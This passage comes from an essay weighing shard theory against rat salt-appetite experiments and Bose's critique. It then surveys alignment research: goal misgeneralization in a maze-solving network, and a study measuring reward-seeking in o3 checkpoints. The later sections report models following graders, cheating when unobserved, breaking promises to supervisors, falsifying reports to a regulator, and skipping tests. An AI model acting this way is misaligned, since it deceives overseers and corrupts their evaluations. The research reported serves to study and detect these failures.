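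One of Miller's findings is harder to reconcile with thesis 7. Twin studies usually find that growing up in the same family has little effect on how similar people become, once researchers account for shared genes. If parents could reliably shape values by what they reward, children from the same home should be more alike than these studies find.

Bose reaches a similar conclusion from everyday experience. Parents can reward a child for eating broccoli or explain what a healthy meal looks like, but they cannot control everything else the child encounters or easily predict what the child will learn from any of it. Neither argument shows that reward has no effect. Parents may treat siblings differently, and the same praise may please one child and embarrass another. Parents have no direct control over the reward signals in a child's brain, so ordinary upbringing is a poor test of what a trainer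 with that control could do. Chan thought the right sequence of rewards must exist in principle but would be hard to find.

### Rats that suddenly want salt

If values come only from past reward, an animal should not be drawn to something that has always been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with rats that had never been short of salt. A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

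After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, then presented the levers the next day without any salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They showed no new interest in the other two levers. The rats had only ever found the salt water disgusting, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

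The juice story cannot easily explain this. Hunger can be part of the context that activates a juice shard, but only because the baby has drunk juice when hungry. These rats had never found salt rewarding in any state. A commenter raised the result under the 2022 post, along with the way hormones prepare a first-time mother to care for her young. Someone conceded in reply that a version of the theory with only reward learning and prediction "loses points" on both.

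The reward signal depends on the state of the body, which is part of the answer. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a reinforcement-learning model that reproduces this effect by adding an inborn drive to keep the body in balance. Shard theory could easily include such a drive. But a change in the reward from tasting salt does not explain why the rats went to the lever before they had tasted any.

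Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, proposes a way that genes could influence a rat's response to a learned cue without specifying where in the cortex the rat stores its knowledge of levers. In this proposal, the learning part of the rat's brain predicts that salt is about to arrive, and an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem receives the prediction. If the body needs salt, the circuit makes the prospect attractive.

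Inborn circuits do not adjust every desire in this way. Byrnes compares the salt result with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty, whereas the salt-starved rats seemed to need no such experience.

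Byrnes suspects that timing explains much of the difference. The salt water arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a tray and open a flap. Balleine's early work supports him. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. If Byrnes is right, inborn circuits can quickly change how an animal responds to something about to happen, while plans that take several steps depend more on past experience. Shard theory would then be wrong about some immediate desires but could still be right about much of what people plan for.

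### Is conscious thought missing from the theory?

Bose's main objection is that shard theory does not address top-down influences. She argues that the conscious mind can connect separate experiences into a single view of the world. For example, a dieter who would instinctively reach for juice can stop and choose water. If he has also heard that diets are bad for mental health, he may remind himself to relax the rules a little.

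Pope and Turner's theory can accommodate most of this example. It includes a planner and shards that use the world model to look ahead, so the shopper can foresee the temptation and act on a goal by avoiding the sweets aisle. It also includes reflective shards that bid for or against keeping other shards, as when someone who likes donuts wishes he didn't. Bose's claim is therefore too strong if "top-down" means only that a goal can override the response to a stimulus.

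Bose's argument is stronger when she asks where the goals come from. People learn by imitation from infancy, and she thinks most of the concepts behind their long-term plans come from watching others or from what others have told them. This fits thesis 4, since a description of the brain's reward circuits would then reveal little about what a person is trying to achieve. But it is a problem for a theory that traces values to a person's own rewards. The dieter may never have been rewarded for being thin or penalized for being overweight, and may simply have believed his doctor.

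A shard theorist could answer that he has often been rewarded for following good advice and pleasing people he respects, and that the new goal grew out of the older shards those rewards formed. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Pope and Turner leave imitation and moral reflection out of their 2022 account. A commenter with 23 years' experience in computational cognitive neuroscience agreed with Bose and argued that people choose explicit goals through a separate process. Bose's reply was less definite: she thought a system trained by reinforcement might begin with low-level shards and develop higher-level goals that influence it from the top down.

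How much the gap matters depends on which behaviour the theory is meant to explain. Bose describes conscious thought as an "occasional interference" that rarely supplies most of a person's motivation, so by her estimate shard theory may explain much of everyday behaviour. But honesty, religious commitment and loyalty to a friend are closer to what people usually mean by values than a liking for donuts, and they often involve long-term plans and other people's ideas.

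Shard theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain how people adopt goals. This gap would make the theory false only if people acquired lasting goals independently of their earlier rewards, and Bose presents no evidence that they do. The salt experiment, however, contradicts the strict claim that every such influence on decisions comes from past reward. To accommodate it, shard theorists would have to add inborn circuits that respond to learned predictions, and then work out how many human desires depend on them.

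## What does the result imply for reasoning about the values of AI systems?

In her subtitle, Bose asks whether shard theory is also a good model of how AI systems learn values, but she barely addresses the question. She notes that the theory might apply to AI because developers often train it by reinforcement learning, and she mentions Turner's proposal for training an AI to care about diamonds. She ends with open questions about top-down control and whether consciousness could emerge in agents trained by reinforcement. To find out what her results mean for AI, readers have to go back to the theory and look at experiments on AI systems.

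### Two ways to reach a conclusion about AI

One way to reason about the values of AI systems is by analogy with people. Human brains learn from reward, yet most adults care more about friends and football than about the reward signal itself. Training might likewise produce AI systems that care more about other things than about reward. The argument works only if people and machines learn in similar ways. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, described shard theory as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime (AXRP, 2023). According to the theory, both involve learning by prediction and by reward.

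One can also argue for applying shard theory to AI without evidence about people. Chan pointed out that the theory could describe AI well even if it failed for humans, because artificial networks start out closer to a blank slate than babies do. But humans inspired the theory, and he thought it would lose much of its credibility if it failed for them.

An inborn circuit probably drew the rats to the salt lever. A language model has no such circuit, so the salt experiment is no reason to doubt that a model's values come from training. But the experiment does weaken the argument from people. If inborn circuits help to keep people attached to food, faces and children, they may be part of the reason few adults would choose wireheading, and a system without them might choose differently.

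Bose's point that people's long-term plans draw mostly on other people's ideas raises another difficulty. Pope and Turner's argument about juice depends on the baby knowing about juice long before she knows about reward. A language model, however, gets its concepts from an enormous amount of human writing, usually before its developers train it with reward, and that writing may include a great deal about rewards and the graders that issue them. Credit assignment could then strengthen a thought the baby never had, such as "do what the grader rewards".

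### Could a reflective system come to want reward?

The longest discussion of AI on Bose's page is in the comments. The former neuroscientist who agreed with her about human goals was almost certainly Seth Herd, who now works on alignment. He considers shard theory "quite correct" about simple networks trained by reinforcement, and thinks such networks should be relatively easy to align. He objects to extending this conclusion to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He argues that an AGI would need explicit goals like those people use to exercise self-control.

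He also thinks agents ignore reward only while they cannot reflect on what drives it. People can predict their own rewards and form theories about them. A more advanced AI with the same ability could work out what reward is and make it a goal.

Bose agreed that an AGI would very likely need explicit goals. She suggested that a system might develop them through instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different aims to find the same things, such as power, useful. She left open whether this would happen by itself as systems grew or whether developers would add explicit goals deliberately. She thought the commenter was right overall about reward. She had wanted to discuss wireheading and addiction in her post but left them out as too much of a tangent. They are central for AI, because a system that wants reward has a motive to satisfy its grader even when the grader is wrong.

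A later LessWrong discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, returns to Chan's nine theses now that many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The main reply says the theory describes current language models fairly well, because they neither maximize a single goal nor treat reward as their target. It warns that smarter systems could do both, and calls this the default result of more intelligence and reflection. The original poster wondered whether shard theory still applies once agentic shards have taken control. Thesis 5 predicts such a takeover, but shard theorists have written much less about the resulting agent.

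This disagreement leads to different approaches to alignment. In his diamond proposal, Turner would first make sure that the AI has a concept of diamonds, then use a series of training situations to build a shard around it. Herd would avoid reinforcement learning as far as possible and make following instructions the AI's central goal. He thinks this could probably work until AI agents are about as competent and autonomous as people, after which "it gets really dicey".

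### Is goal misgeneralization a separate problem?

Alignment researchers often divide their work into outer alignment, which means choosing an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the AI to pursue that objective. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment. In thesis 8, Chan reports the shard theorists' view that this division is misleading. They think an imperfect reward can still produce good values, because errors in the reward and errors in what the agent learns from it may cancel out. For example, a parent who praises a child for sharing toys rewards visible generosity, but the child may come to care about the other children.

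Bose discusses thesis 8 together with thesis 4 and doesn't quite answer it. She takes it to mean that nobody needs to worry about misgeneralization, because researchers can study how reward and training data interact to produce shards. She replies that conscious plans and other people's ideas also affect behaviour, and that reward varies, because a third glass of juice may be disgusting even if the first was delicious. These are good reasons to expect human behaviour to be hard to predict, but they don't settle how researchers should divide their work.

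Her comments on upbringing are more relevant. Trainers can safely ignore the distinction only if they know which values a series of rewards will produce, which is possible according to thesis 7. Parents often don't know this about their children.

Chan sympathised with thesis 8 but wanted to keep the division, because it lets researchers work on problems such as improving human feedback without solving every problem of generalization at the same time. He also gave an example of how hard it can be to control what a network learns. Four small networks learned the same arithmetic task from the same data with the same settings. Each found a solution built from a few wave frequencies, but three networks used four main frequencies and one used three. An earlier network had used five. The differences seemed to come from the random numbers each network started with. Trainers who hope to choose an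 AI's values by adjusting its rewards may face similar variation, although an arithmetic method is not a value and these networks did not learn from reward.

### A maze with cheese in it

Chan suggested that researchers look for shards in small agents trained by reinforcement. Turner and several colleagues did so in a project they published on LessWrong in March 2023 and as a paper that October. The paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examines a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. The network had 3.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a modern language model.

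During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. The second behaviour is a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

To find out what determined whether the network went to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time, which eliminates more than a third of the errors. It used the distance from the corner to the cheese and the distance from the split to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so cheese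 that looked close attracted the network more. In shard theory, the sight of sweets affects a shopper in much the same way.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a grid of 256 numbers. Eleven channels seemed to track the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in these eleven channels with the values the channels had in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

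They could even redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably has other circuits for finding cheese.

The study supports theses 1 and 2 because it found a learned influence that depends on context and concerns an object in the maze. Turner considers it evidence that real systems develop several situational shards. But more than one prediction in six was still wrong. The study also could not test Herd's concern, because nothing in training gave the network a concept of reward.

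### Do language models pursue reward?

Language models are a better test because they can reason about their graders. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a program that scores answers in training or a monitor that watches the model in use. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about this and answers 4.

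Written reasoning like this is not a reliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Telling a model what the grader wants isn't reliable either, since the model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. In the texts for one copy, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The texts for the other copy swapped these preferences.

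The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points. This gap measures how far the model follows the grader when another authority disagrees. Testing only one copy could not measure this, because training on articles about comprehensions might make any model use them more.

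Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. In tests that set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed comparatively small.

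They found a similar pattern for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs, and the other had learned that they reward honesty. This belief had little effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on the late one's.

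To check the method, the researchers tried it on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. On comprehensions, this version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained in a similar way changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less strongly. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests that the method could also measure other tendencies a model might hide when it notices a test.

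Chan had expected something like this. In 2022 he argued that as developers train AI on more kinds of task, fewer stand-ins for reward will match it perfectly, so training will increasingly favour systems that aim at reward itself. A commenter replied that programmers don't want such systems and will design training to avoid them. Chan answered that programmers who stop training when a second measure looks good are, in effect, selecting for a high score on both measures. He thought treating reward as the agent's goal was a decent first approximation, like Newton's mechanics in physics.

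The growing gap fits Chan's argument better than thesis 4. It also counts against the LessWrong reply's claim that current models don't treat reward as their target, and it suggests that Herd's concern applies well before AGI. Shard theory as a whole can still accommodate the result, because Pope and Turner allow for a shard that values reward. A shard theorist could also describe the late checkpoint's honesty as an influence that depends on context, including beliefs about grading. But because the theory is compatible with either outcome, the researchers could not have used it to predict which one would occur.

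The result comes from one training run without safety training, and finished products may behave differently. It also doesn't explain why the late checkpoints follow the grader. They might value the grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a way to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to separate these motives in one model. That model reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think that its words supported almost any interpretation.

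Other evidence suggests that awareness of grading occurs in more than one run. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. But a model that knows it is being tested may still be wrong about what its testers want. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that obeying them will earn the reward.

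### Why cheating is not the same as wanting reward

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, is easier to observe than a motive. If one model cheats in 1 percent of test runs and another in 60 percent, those rates alone are not enough to conclude that the second model wants reward more.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that cheats often may have learned a narrow habit, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without considering who grades the result. That habit resembles the baby's early reflex to grab juice. The model has the habit because reward strengthened it, but the model need not be aiming for reward.

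A low rate is just as ambiguous. A model that strongly seeks its grader's approval will behave well if it believes the grader punishes cheating, and may cheat once it believes nobody is checking. An honest model and an approval-seeking one could therefore get the same score. Højmark and colleagues expect models that cheat in sophisticated and varied ways to be more likely to seek reward in general, and the gpt-oss-120b result supports this. But to tell the two apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues recommend doing this at checkpoints during training, because a model that has learned to please its graders may do well on developers' pre-release tests.
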